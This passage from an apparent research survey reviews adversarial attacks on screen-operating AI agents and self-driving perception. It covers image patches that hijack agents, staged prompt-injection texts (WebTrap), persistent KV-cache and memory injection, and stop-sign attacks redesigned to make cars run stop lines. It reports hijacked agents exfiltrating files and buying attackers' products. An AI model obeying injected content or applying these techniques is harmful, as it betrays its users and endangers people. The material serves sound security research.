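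Models can also misplace clicks when no one has computed pixel changes to fool them. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested three models with 7 billion parameters on ordinary web pages. Setting the browser's zoom to 70% lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Accuracy was 27 to 56 points lower when the instruction described an element by its position, as in "the button above" another item, than when it named the element. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) shows that an attacker without access to the model can also cause such errors by adding harmless-looking icons to the screenshot. Carefully chosen icons disrupted grounding across 19 models, and on the most resistant ones they worked 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as randomly placed icons. The added icons are visible to anyone who looks at the screen, unlike the changes in an altered photo.

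## Experiments that run whole tasks

After clicking on the seller's jet ski, the agent still has to get through the product page, the cart and the checkout to complete the sale. Wu and colleagues ran their tasks to the end, but started them at the trigger image. Four other groups have tested image attacks over several steps, with very different results.

Two studies of visible text cover questions that the image studies leave open. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks with goals that take many steps to complete. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often phone agents come across the attacker's content at all. Because a model can read visible text directly, the success rates in these studies are a poor guide to those of altered images. They are a better guide to what happens once an agent has started on the attacker's goal.

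| Attack | Form | When the agent meets it | How often the agent sees it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHijack | Image | On a web page it visits during the task | No published rate | A changed file, setting or service |
| Malicious image patch | Image | After one to ten steps | In every scored screenshot | The exact text of a harmful program |
| WebMirage | Image | At one chosen decision point | Once per run | A finished purchase, booking or choice of provider |
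| Chameleon | Image | On the homepage | In the one attacked run | The attacker's web page opens |
| WebTrap | Visible text | On up to three pages along its route | The first text always, the others only if it follows the route | The attacker's whole goal |
| MobileProbe | Visible text or a fake dialog box | On one chosen screen | In 77% to 88% of tasks if the screen is fixed in advance | A changed state on the phone, or a tap on "Accept" |

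### Whether the agent reaches the attack

Pr(seen) is 1 in tests that start with the altered image on the screen. Jin and colleagues measured Pr(seen) with 83 attacks in 12 phone apps, using user tasks from a benchmark whose tasks average about 28 steps. A security expert performed each task and chose the screen where the attacker's content would appear. Three agents then attempted the same tasks.

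An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached the chosen screen in 13.3% of tasks, or 12.0% when a second model helped it locate buttons and other elements. GUI-Owl, a model with 8 billion parameters that can run on a phone, missed the screen in 22.9% of tasks, apparently because it strayed from the expected route more often. Counting these tasks as failed attacks makes all three agents look more resistant than they are, and inflates the result most for GUI-Owl, which navigated worst.

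When software instead chose the screen from a record of each agent's own route, the miss rates fell to between 3.6% and 6.0%. Some misses remained because an agent can take different routes through the same task. A real seller can't move a product photo to suit each agent, so the fixed-screen results are closer to the seller's situation. Even those results favour the attacker, because the expert knew what the user would ask for.

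### A patch that appears after several steps

With greedy decoding, Aichberger and colleagues' general patches had succeeded on every new combination of prompt and screen, but in those tests the agent saw the patch before taking any action. In a further test, the agent started at a desktop with no open windows and was asked to summarise the latest content on a social media site. It took between one and ten steps to open a browser and find the site. The researchers then inserted each patch into screenshots of the site and checked whether the model's next answer was the complete harmful program.

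| Attacker's program | Screenshots | Greedy success at the start of a task | Greedy success after one to ten steps | Sampled success after one to ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload the computer's memory | Used to compute the patch | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Overload the computer's memory | New | 100% | 67% | 45% |
| Open a particular website | Used to compute the patch | 100% | 61% | 69% |
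| Open a particular website | New | 100% | 42% | 38% |

After the agent had taken real steps, the model's input also contained the agent's own notes and descriptions of its earlier actions. The user's request was new too, but a dozen other new requests had not made the patches less effective with greedy decoding, so the record of earlier steps is the more likely cause of the drop. PRAC also became less effective when its search left out this record. An attacker could presumably regain some effectiveness by varying the record during the search, as Chameleon does with random past actions.

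The sampled rates are based on little evidence. The agent reached the site in only one of five attempts at that setting, so all the sampled results in the table come from one successful run. An agent that unreliable would rarely encounter the patch.

This test checks the model's text but not a final state. That matters less here than for most attacks, because one answer contains the whole attack and the agent's software runs whatever Python code the model writes. Aichberger and colleagues chose this single-answer design because they had found that attacks that only steer an agent towards harm often fail later, as the compromised agent can't work out the harmful program by itself.

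### One wrong choice carried to the end

WebMirage also needs only one wrong answer, but the agent then has to complete the rest of the task itself. Han and colleagues ran SeeAct from the user's request to the end of the task on 13 public websites, with five models and 1,710 tasks per model. The altered image appeared when the agent was choosing among listings. A run counted as a success only if the agent chose the attacker's listing and then completed the purchase, booking or selection of a provider. Step success was 90.0% and task success was 86.9%.

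The difference amounts to 265 of 8,550 runs. The researchers examined the record of each one and assigned it a main cause.

| Type of site | Step success | Task success | Runs lost after the choice | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 93.8% | 91.4% | 73 | Pop-ups (46 runs) |
| Accommodation | 94.4% | 90.6% | 67 | Pop-ups (30 runs) |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.8% | 76 | Logins (45 runs) |
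| Home services | 74.0% | 70.5% | 49 | Logins (37 runs) |

Across all the sites, login requirements caused 43.4% of these losses, pop-ups 31.7% and page-loading errors 15.5%. In the other 9.4%, or 25 runs, the agent moved away from the attacker's listing even though nothing blocked it. The agents had chosen that listing in about 7,700 runs, so they abandoned it without being blocked in roughly 1 of every 300.

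Two features of the test help explain why so little was lost. Han and colleagues used only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack, so it had already got from a listing to a finished order. An agent that normally abandons half its purchases would probably abandon many of the attacker's too. The attacker's listing was also a plausible answer to the request. If a user asks for a brightly coloured guitar that isn't too expensive, and the agent picks the attacker's bright, affordable guitar, it has no reason to reconsider on later pages. With the 3,500-dollar jet ski, it does, because the checkout page conflicts with the user's request for the cheapest one.

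The 86.9% figure is for familiar page arrangements. On new arrangements, step success was about 86%. If the agents completed the same share of the wrong choices there, task success would be about 83%.

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller closed-loop test of Chameleon, in which the agent's actions changed the page it saw next. They built an offline local copy of the music site NetEase Cloud Music and asked an agent based on UI-TARS-7B-DPO to open the first recommended playlist. The agent did so when the recommendations included an ordinary picture, but immediately went to the attacker's promotional page when the altered picture was in the same place.

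This single demonstration can't show how often the attack would work. On simulated screenshots of the same site, the success rate against the same model was 41%. The sandbox run was also short, since the altered picture was on the site's first page and the attacker needed only one action.

### Goals that need several deviations

Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of causing each wrong action it needs, and the agent completes 95% of the tasks it works on (both numbers are invented). If one wrong choice is enough, the attack succeeds in 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of runs. The agent's competence helps the attacker here, because everything after the wrong choice is normal work on the user's task. If the attack needs four separate wrong actions, it has to override the user's request four times. With an 80% chance for each action once the earlier ones have happened, it succeeds in only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of runs.

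The AgentHijack tests by Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of the WebTrap study) are closer to the second case. The agent has to open a terminal, a window for typing commands, then enter the attacker's command. The 15 attacker goals include copying a private key, changing a settings file, deleting a folder and stopping a network service. The researchers combined these goals with two web pages and four harmless user tasks, and ran each of the 120 combinations once on each of five models. The patch appeared on a page the agent visited during the user's task, and a script checked the computer's final state.

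All four user tasks already required a terminal, because the agent had to write something such as a work log or the installed version of Python. This made the attack easier. An agent booking a hotel would have had to depart further from its task to open one.

| Model | Target text | Parsed action | Changed state | Share of parsed actions that changed the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84% |
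| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% | 33% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% | 13% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

The overall success rate was 20.3%, but it varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-4B accounted for 67 of the 122 successes, and the other four models averaged only 11.5%. UI-TARS is the clearest case of an isolated test being misleading. It produced the attacker's text every time, but the attack never achieved its goal.

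The models also failed in different ways. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands instead of usable actions, while EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page. The Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's task, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Besides the wrong-window problem, a correctly parsed command could fail because the actions ran in the wrong order or the agent lacked permission. Most of these errors would also spoil a harmless task, and only the Qwen models' return to the user's task looks like recovery from the attack.

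The parser may not cause all of the drop from target text to parsed action, because the text score was measured partly offline. On live pages, cropping, compression and small layout changes can disturb the patch, which was very sensitive to position. In a control test, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its intended position and in none of 96 trials at eight surrounding positions. Liu and colleagues logged whether the patch entered the screenshot but did not publish how often it did, so the parser's share of the drop is unknown.

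An attack can succeed without disrupting the user's task. In one run, the user asked for help installing a program. The agent opened a terminal, copied a file into the attacker's folder and then went back to the installation. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would not have noticed the attack.

### Goals begun and goals completed

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested longer goals by extending WASP, a benchmark of visible-text attacks that requires the agent to complete the attacker's whole goal. In their version, the user asks the agent to find a particular page and answer a question about it. The attacker wants the agent to leave the route to that page, enter a restricted part of the site and carry out an operation there, such as adding an access key.

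The researchers first tried simple detours. They used text instructions on one page to direct the agent to another page, or along a path through several, and then back to the user's task. The longer detours succeeded less often.

For the full goals, they recorded two rates: the share of runs in which a language model judged that any step pursued the attacker's goal, and the share in which a separate check confirmed that the agent completed it. The table shows results for the longest user tasks on a GitLab site, which hosts software projects. Each row covers 24 runs with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as the agent's model.

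| Visible-text attack | Agent began the goal | Agent completed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| WebTrap | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| WASP text written with knowledge of the user's task | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| WASP text written without this knowledge | 87.5% | 33.3% |
| Combined Attack, which claims that the user's instructions have changed | 45.8% | 37.5% |
| WASP text in a link, written with knowledge of the user's task | 16.7% | 0.0% |

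The two plain WASP texts got the agent to start on the attacker's goal almost equally often, in 22 and 21 of the 24 runs. But the agent completed that goal in 14 runs with the better-informed text and in only eight with the other. A test that stopped at the first wrong step would have shown little difference between the two attacks.

These completion rates are probably higher than they would be for real attacker goals. Liu, Pan and colleagues simplified the operations in the restricted area so that an agent wouldn't appear safe just because it was unable to finish them.

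WebTrap raises the completion rate by making the attacker's goal look like part of the user's task. It places up to three texts along the agent's route. The first only gives directions. The second presents the attacker's goal as a step the agent must complete before it can finish the user's task, and the last is a request to complete that goal and return. Over 126 runs with long user tasks on GitLab and a Reddit site, the agent completed both goals in 47.6% of runs and only the attacker's in 9.5%. The user therefore still got an answer in five-sixths of the successful attacks.

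An attack can fail completely when it requires an action that the user's task doesn't involve. In a test with folders instead of web pages, the attacker wanted the agent to find a confidential file, read it and email its contents, but the user's task didn't involve email. Three of the four older attacks got the agent to start on the attacker's goal in 10% to 15% of 20 runs, but it never finished. WebTrap got it to start in 40% of runs and to finish in 25%.

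Reminders had a similar effect on the web tasks. One defence added the user's task and a warning about injected instructions to the system prompt, the request and every result the agent received. The agent still started pursuing the attacker's goal in 91.7% of runs, but completed it in only 12.5%, down from 66.7%. With a warning in the system prompt alone, it completed the goal in 29.2%. Each reminder seems to give the agent another chance to return to the user's task, as in the recovery calculation earlier. The repeated reminders also reduced the agent's success on the user's task from 75.0% to 58.3%. They would probably help less against WebMirage, because an agent that buys the attacker's guitar is still following the user's request.

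That recovery calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to notice a mistake at every later step. WebTrap's results cast some doubt on this. In the folder test, agents generally became more likely to stay on their current path the deeper they went, whether or not the path was correct. WebTrap also completed its goal more often when the user's task was long (66.7%) than when it was medium (58.3%) or short (50.0%). But each group had 24 runs, so the gap between one length and the next is only two runs.

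### Whether more capable agents close the gap

A more capable agent is more likely to finish whatever it starts, including the attacker's goal. Liu, Pan and colleagues tested WebTrap on four other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash began pursuing the attacker's goal in every case but completed it in only half. It also completed 45.8% of the user's tasks under attack, which suggests it had trouble finishing long tasks of any kind. GLM-4.5-Air completed every attacker goal it began pursuing, and its success rate was 91.7% for both the attacker's goals and the user's tasks. Wu and colleagues likewise found that agents that completed more ordinary tasks tended to be easier to attack.

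Capability may also make an agent less likely to start on the attacker's goal or more likely to abandon it. In AgentHijack, the attack changed the computer's state in 55.8% of runs with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 14.2% with the 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model produced the target text less often, and a smaller share of its parsed actions had the intended result. But this is only one pair of models, and Liu and colleagues computed a separate patch for each, so the larger model's patch may have been weaker.

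MobileProbe's results depend on how much effort the attacker makes. With ready-made texts, attacks succeeded in 6.8% of trials against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34.5% against the much smaller GUI-Owl. These trials used screens selected from each agent's own route. On the expert's fixed screens, the rates would be roughly 6% and 28%. GUI-Owl missed more of those screens than Gemini did, but this would offset little of its greater vulnerability.

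Jin and colleagues then let software refine the attack on each task in up to 15 trials against the live agent. The success rate rose to 85.1% for both models, eliminating Gemini's earlier advantage. The researchers had also chosen goals that suited this kind of attack. Each was a single outcome that the agent could reach by slightly changing what it was already doing, without a new chain of actions.

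Greater agent capability would help an attack like WebMirage very little, because the agents already completed about 97% of the purchases and bookings that began with the wrong choice. An agent that handled pop-ups better would raise that share slightly. Greater capability could help attacks with goals like AgentHijack's much more. A stronger agent would probably write fewer malformed commands and type into the wrong window less often, so the attack would succeed more often unless the agent also became better at returning to the user's task. Better task completion doesn't guarantee better recovery, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low recovery score showed earlier.

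## Experiments that remove the image from view

In nearly all the image tests so far, the agent acts while the altered picture is on the screen. A real shopping agent may open the seller's jet ski listing, then visit ten others before deciding. By then the photo is off the screen and can affect the decision only through what the agent's software has kept.

### What an agent keeps after leaving a page

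Agents differ widely in what they keep from earlier steps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives several examples. SecAgent, a phone agent, keeps text summaries. CausalCache saves every screenshot to disk and returns a limited selection to the model's input, which led to more completed desktop tasks than summaries alone. Other agents compress older screenshots. At each step of Chameleon's sandbox run, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the current screenshot and a history of its actions.

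| What the agent keeps | Example | How the photo could still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Recent screenshots | Anthropic's suggested default of three | The model still sees the photo |
| Screenshots on disk | CausalCache | The photo returns if the software selects that screenshot |
| A history of actions | Chameleon's sandbox agent | An earlier wrong action stays on record |
| A text summary | SecAgent | A false statement may enter the summary |
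| Cached internal states | Systems that drop an image but keep later computations | Those computations may still reflect the photo |
| Long-term memory | Assistants that store images for later use | The photo or its caption returns in another task |

A summary can also help the seller by leaving out the user's constraints. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on text in which software that condenses long conversations kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. If the word "cheapest" disappears from the record of the request, the $3,500 price no longer counts against the seller's jet ski, even if the altered photo has no lasting effect. Shah and Kathrotia say nobody has measured this kind of loss for screenshot histories.

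At each layer of a language model, every token has a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers. To process a new token, the model compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens to get attention weights, then adds up those tokens' values in proportion to the weights. Software stores the keys and values as cached internal states in a key/value cache, or KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

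Beyond the first layer, a token's key and value also contain information from earlier parts of the input. Suppose the model describes a photo, and the software then deletes the photo's entries from the cache. The entries for the words of the description remain, and the model computed them while the photo's entries were still there.

### An image that stays in the conversation

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, February 2026) presents an attack designed to take effect late in a conversation. A user finds an attractive photo online, gives it to a chatbot and asks where the place is. The chatbot answers correctly, then helps with unrelated matters. When the user later asks which stock to buy, it recommends GameStop.

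The attacker chooses the later question t and the answer z. In simplified notation, the objective is:

maximise log p(y₁ | t₁, x + δ) + log p(z | c, t, x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i

Here t₁ is the user's opening question, y₁ is a normal answer to it, and c is the conversation up to the later question. The first term keeps the opening reply normal. An attack without this term often made the model mention the attacker's product in unrelated replies.

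The search also varies the length of the conversation c. Every five steps it adds another question and answer, up to eight turns, and then starts again with the shortest conversation. This extends averaging over conditions to conversation length. An earlier type of attack, which used neither the normal opening reply nor a conversation, failed almost completely after the first turn.

Schlarmann and Hein tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They used 20 photos of landmarks to promote a stock or an invented political party, and 20 ordinary photos to promote a phone or a car. The conversations ran to 27 turns, and in some, more than 10,000 tokens separated the photo from the chosen question. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's answer and had not mentioned it earlier.

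The researchers plot success turn by turn rather than giving one overall rate. The attack worked on some images for every model and every goal, and it could still work after more than 25 unrelated turns. Qwen3-VL was generally more resistant than Qwen2.5-VL. Images computed on Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other developers had built from it.

The car was an "Apple iCar", which doesn't exist, and the models often invented reasons to buy one. In one failed attempt, Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac to a user who wanted a car, then pointed out that an iMac is a desktop computer.

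These conversations lack some of the obstacles of an agent's task. The photo stays in the model's input throughout, and nothing else in the conversation is relevant to which stock to buy. By contrast, a shopping agent has a specific request and a page with prices.

### Hiding the image before the question

In the October 2026 follow-up, *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the photo by setting the attention weights on it to zero just before the chosen question. The original attack's success rate fell to 0%, and the model declined the request in normal language.

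They then computed new images for this situation. The first term of the objective stays the same, but the second becomes:

E_c[log p(z | c, t, K(x + δ, c))]

K(x + δ, c) is the cached keys and values of the conversation's text, which the model computed while it had access to the photo. E_c is the average over conversations. The model has no access to the photo when it answers the chosen question, so changing the pixels can make z more likely only by changing K. Dobre and colleagues call the result Persistent Visual Memory Injection, or P-VMI.

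On Qwen3-VL-8B, P-VMI succeeded in about 80% to 90% of cases with the landmark photos and 40% to 60% with the ordinary ones. The attacks promoted different things in the two sets, so the gap may come from the goals rather than the photos. Success rates were broadly similar when the researchers hid the photo right after the opening reply, as long as they had computed the image for that condition.

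The attack sometimes damaged the unrelated replies. An extra term in the objective largely fixed this when the photo stayed visible until the chosen question. When the photo disappeared after the opening reply, the term did not consistently improve those replies, and it lowered the attack's success rate from 62% to 32% for the car and from 50% to 18% for the phone.

Success also declined as the conversation grew, to about 20% for the phone in the main test's longest conversations. The search had used at most six unrelated turns, so for the stock goal Dobre and colleagues repeated it with up to 12 and up to 20 turns, and tested the images in conversations of up to 100 turns.

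| Most unrelated turns in the search | Success after 100 turns, best of three versions of each image | Success after 100 turns, average of the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 23% |
| 12 | 85% | 42% |

The researchers picked the best version of each image using the same conversations they report results for. An attacker could also test several versions before publishing one, but couldn't test them on the victim's own conversation. A careful attacker could therefore reasonably expect a rate between 42% and 85%. Using up to 20 turns in the search didn't improve the rate further.

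P-VMI also worked on Gemma-4-12B, in which 40 of the 48 layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. It succeeded in over 90% of conversations with up to three unrelated turns and in 73% of those with six.

An agent's history grows much faster than a chat's. The effect of the images computed with up to 12 turns held steady up to about 6,500 tokens. At 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot, an agent would reach that length after about four to six screenshots. The comparison is rough, because a series of screenshots may weaken the effect more or less than the same amount of text.

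Both studies tested conversations rather than agents that operate a screen. In both, the attacker had white-box access to the target model or, in the transfer test, to the model that the target was built from. Dobre and colleagues didn't test whether P-VMI transfers to models that the attacker can't inspect.

### Swapping the cached states

An altered photo might also influence the wording of the unrelated replies, and that wording could then lead the model to the attacker's answer. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the cached states, Dobre and colleagues generated a conversation with the altered photo, then had the model process the same text with the original photo. They combined parts of the two resulting caches, hid the photo and asked the chosen question.

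The table covers only cases in which the complete attack had worked, so its first row is 100% by design.

| Cached states of the first turn | Cached states of later turns | Success when the photo was visible until the question | Success when the photo was visible only in the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the altered photo | From the altered photo | 100% | 100% |
| From the altered photo | From the original photo | 7% | 76% |
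| From the original photo | From the altered photo | 20% | 0% |
| From the original photo | From the original photo | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the wording alone is not enough to make the attack succeed. The model wrote those replies under the altered photo's influence, yet it never gave the attacker's answer when the cached states came from the original photo. The reverse test used a conversation written with the original photo and cached states from the altered one. The attack succeeded in 57% of cases if the photo had been visible until the question, and in 92% if it had been visible only in the first turn.

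The location of the influence depended on how long the model could see the photo. If the model could see it only in the first turn, that turn's states were usually enough for the attack to work. If the photo was visible in every turn, the attack mostly needed the states of the whole conversation.

Dobre and colleagues also looked for a sign of the attack in the model's internal numbers just before it answered. A score along a single direction in those numbers ranked a successful attack above a failed one about nine times out of ten. They computed the score by comparing each run with a run on the original photo, which a defender wouldn't normally have. They didn't test whether removing this direction would stop the attack.

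### When a summary replaces the conversation

In a harder test, the model wrote a summary of the conversation and could then attend only to the summary, the system prompt and anything after the summary. The software kept the summary's cached states instead of having the model reread the text. An attack counted as failed if the summary mentioned the attacker's stock or party.

Overall, the attack still succeeded in 89% of conversations if the photo had been visible while the model wrote the summary, and in 70% if it had been visible only in the first turn. Over four further turns, the success rate fell from 96% to 78% in the first case and from 76% to 56% in the second. The researchers again chose the best of three versions of each image. Some summaries and replies were damaged, and when success also required a coherent summary and recommendation, with no failed reply along the way, the overall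 rates were 64% and 57%.

Dobre and colleagues didn't test systems that read the summary as plain text in a new session. The cache swap suggests that P-VMI would fail there, because text alone never produced the attacker's answer. But a false statement about a product could still pass into the summary and affect a later choice.

Developers can therefore prevent this by recomputing the cached states after removing an image. Recomputing takes time and memory, and Dobre and colleagues cite evidence that it can also lower accuracy. Some servers do it automatically. Zhang and Yang (2026) explain in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that a common kind of cache reuses stored states only for opening text that is still present in the request. Deleting a screenshot from the middle of a conversation would force a server with this kind of cache to recompute everything after the screenshot.

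Zhang and Yang studied a related fault in agents that work with text. The agent reads an attacker's text. The application then rejects that line of work and deletes it from the transcript, but the server keeps the cached states. In 25 of 63 cases, the agent then sent a sensitive file to the attacker's address instead of the authorised one. Rebuilding the cache reduced this to zero.

This fault doesn't need an optimised image, because the deleted text's keys and values are still in the cache, where the model can attend to them directly. P-VMI is harder because its influence must remain in the states of other, harmless text. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave.

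### Images that return from long-term memory

Some assistants store images and retrieve them weeks later, so an image's influence does not have to last in between. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) tested this with five memory systems for chat assistants. The attack changed the pixel values of photos by up to 16 steps out of 255, using public CLIP models and no access to the assistant's own model.

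When other text in the conversation described the original photo, the assistant recalled the attacker's version in 61.6% of tests. The altered photo was nearly as effective as storing a genuine picture of the attacker's content, which succeeded in 67.9% of tests. Without that description, the attack succeeded in 58.4% of tests.

Part of the reason is that these systems can store a caption alongside the image. If the captioner misreads a photo, as in Wu and colleagues' captioner attack, the caption becomes a plain false sentence. In a smaller test, strong blurring before captioning cut average attack success from 35.9% to 15.6%. Screening the captions with a language model had no effect because the false captions read like ordinary ones.

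*Visual Inception* (2026), which studies shopping recommenders with a memory, defines the influence of one stored image as a difference:

influence = Pr(attacker's goal | full memory) − Pr(attacker's goal | memory without the image)

The subtraction removes cases where the system would have recommended the attacker's product anyway. The resulting difference would also be a good measure for an agent that has left a page.

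In *MemVenom*, the closest test on agents that read screenshots, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang from Chameleon's author) planted images and text in the memory of three web agents. A visual mark on a later page made the agent retrieve the planted entries, which directed it towards a goal such as a payment or a deletion. Reported success ranged from 22.5% to 99.2%, depending on the agent, model and goal.

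Most of that success doesn't depend on altered pixels. In one comparison, planted text alone succeeded 73.6% of the time. Adding barely visible writing to an image raised this to 84.9%, and adding an optimised pixel change raised it to 94.0%. The attacker can also write directly to the agent's memory and place a mark on a later page, whereas the jet ski seller can only change one photo.

Each reported rate also comes from multiplying two rates rather than from running whole tasks. The first is how often the agent retrieved the entries, and the second is how often it then took the attacker's action. The researchers must have measured the two separately, because the action rate was still 94% in a variant where the agent never retrieved the entries. SeeAct, one of the three agents, completed only 12% to 18% of its ordinary tasks before the attack, so it probably could not often have finished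 a long task for the attacker.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a case closer to the seller's position, in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the attacker's instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. That attack used instructions rather than an altered photo. None of these studies gives a screen-operating agent an altered photo, removes the photo from its history and then measures what the agent does.

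## Closed-loop tests of driving systems

A self-driving car's software can remember an object after the camera stops detecting it, and driving researchers have measured how well this protects the car. Years before researchers studying screen agents did, they found that an attack can fool a model without changing the outcome. After the 2017 dispute over road signs, attackers learned to fool detectors more reliably, but few researchers checked whether this changed how a car drove. A closed-loop test checks this by letting the system drive, in a simulator or on a real surface.

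### How a tracker absorbs missed detections

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the modular design that dominated industrial systems at the time. A detector draws a box around each sign, car or pedestrian in a camera frame. A tracker links each object's boxes across successive frames into a track, a record of the object's position and speed. The planner uses the tracks to choose a path and a speed, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. A missed detection therefore affects the car's behaviour only if it changes a track.

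*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) analyses a common type of tracker. The tracker creates a track once the detector has found an object in a set number of consecutive frames, and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. While detections are missing, the tracker estimates the object's position from its last known speed.

Suppose the tracker deletes a stop sign after five consecutive misses, and the detector repeatedly misses an altered sign for four frames and then finds it in the fifth. The attack succeeds in 80% of frames, but every fifth frame resets the count, so the tracker keeps the sign and the car stops. An attack that caused only five misses, all in a row, would make the tracker delete the sign.

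Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation that, for a camera recording 30 frames per second, a tracker create a track after six detections and delete it after 60 misses. An attack could then hide the sign in 59 of every 60 frames, or 98.3%, without causing the tracker to delete the track. Shen and colleagues cite this calculation as an example of how a 98% success rate against a detector may leave tracking unaffected.

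The 98% figure is calculated for one setting and assumes that misses are spaced in the way that most helps the defender. If the attack had an independent 98% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, the probability of no detection in a given run of 60 frames would be 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30%. With a 90% chance per frame, it would be about 0.2%.

An attacker who knows the tracker's rules can also exploit them. Jia and colleagues hid a car's true box and made the detector output a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker treated the shifted box as the same car, now moving sideways. When the attack stopped, the track had drifted too far to match the real car. At the recommended setting, the false track can last two seconds, and the real car can go without a track for 0.2 seconds. In 20 recorded video clips, altering three frames in a row broke the match nearly every time, while an attack that only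 hid the car succeeded at most about 25% of the time. The researchers altered recordings, so the test doesn't show how a self-driving car on the move would have reacted.

### The 2022 survey

Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and found that 74.6% of the attacks and defences were tested only on a component, such as the detector. For camera object detection, the most studied component, only 7.4% were tested on the whole driving system. In research on drones and speech recognition, by contrast, nearly all attack studies tested the whole system. Driving studies probably do so less often partly because a suitable research car costs about $250,000.

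A later review suggests that such tests remained a small field. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, started with 9,748 search results and kept 21 papers. They also filtered by place of publication, so the numbers don't show what share of all attack studies tested a whole vehicle.

Shen and colleagues also ran their own simulation of three stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Two attacks never made the car cross the stop line. The third succeeded only at 10 miles per hour, although it hid the sign in over 90% of frames within the last ten metres. At higher speeds, the car was already tracking the sign and reached it before enough missed detections accumulated for the car to drop the track.

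### Stop-sign attacks and SysAdv

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* explains in more detail why such attacks fail. The researchers tested five attack-detector pairs, drawn from three published attack methods and four detectors. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often the detector missed the sign in each stretch of road. A simulator then randomly dropped detections at those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, planner and controller.

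At 25 to 35 miles per hour, none of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line. The car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, so the outcome depends on whether the tracker is still following the sign at that distance. In one case, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The detector scores also made the attacks look stronger than they were. The highest score, 71.2%, was for an attack on the detector YOLOv2. It was averaged over all distances, including those beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 didn't find an unaltered sign either. An unaltered sign would have scored about 66% by the same measure.

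The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the whole car and called the result SysAdv. Earlier attackers had used Expectation over Transformation with all sign sizes equally likely. But a sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with width

s = f · L / D

where f is the camera's focal length. An approaching car spends most of its time far from the sign, where the sign looks small and grows slowly. At constant speed, the share of frames with a given apparent width is proportional to 1/s², so the sign appears 50 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears 100 pixels wide. SysAdv draws sizes from this distribution. It also limits the search to distances between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where the car can no longer stop in time.

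The table shows how often the car crossed the stop line, with ten runs per cell.

| Detector and speed | Original attack | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
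| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average rises from 0% to about 72%. The 10% result also required an extra term that smooths the printed pattern. The redesigned attack on YOLOv3 fooled the detector 70.4% of the time, slightly less often than the original attack on YOLOv2. But it worked at the distances where the car had to decide, so it caused violations in 40% and 100% of runs, while the YOLOv2 attack caused none.

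The original attacks' zero violation rates depend partly on the test conditions. With gentler braking and different tracker settings, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% of runs at one setting and 50% at another. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance at 35 miles per hour from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to react while the sign is still small and easier to hide. The simulator also dropped each detection independently, which rarely produces a long run of misses. If a real detector's misses come in clusters, the original attacks would cause more violations than they did in the simulation.

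The zero results also don't apply to other kinds of object. An existing attack that hides a pedestrian with a patterned T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs when unmodified, and in 82% with SysAdv's changes.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

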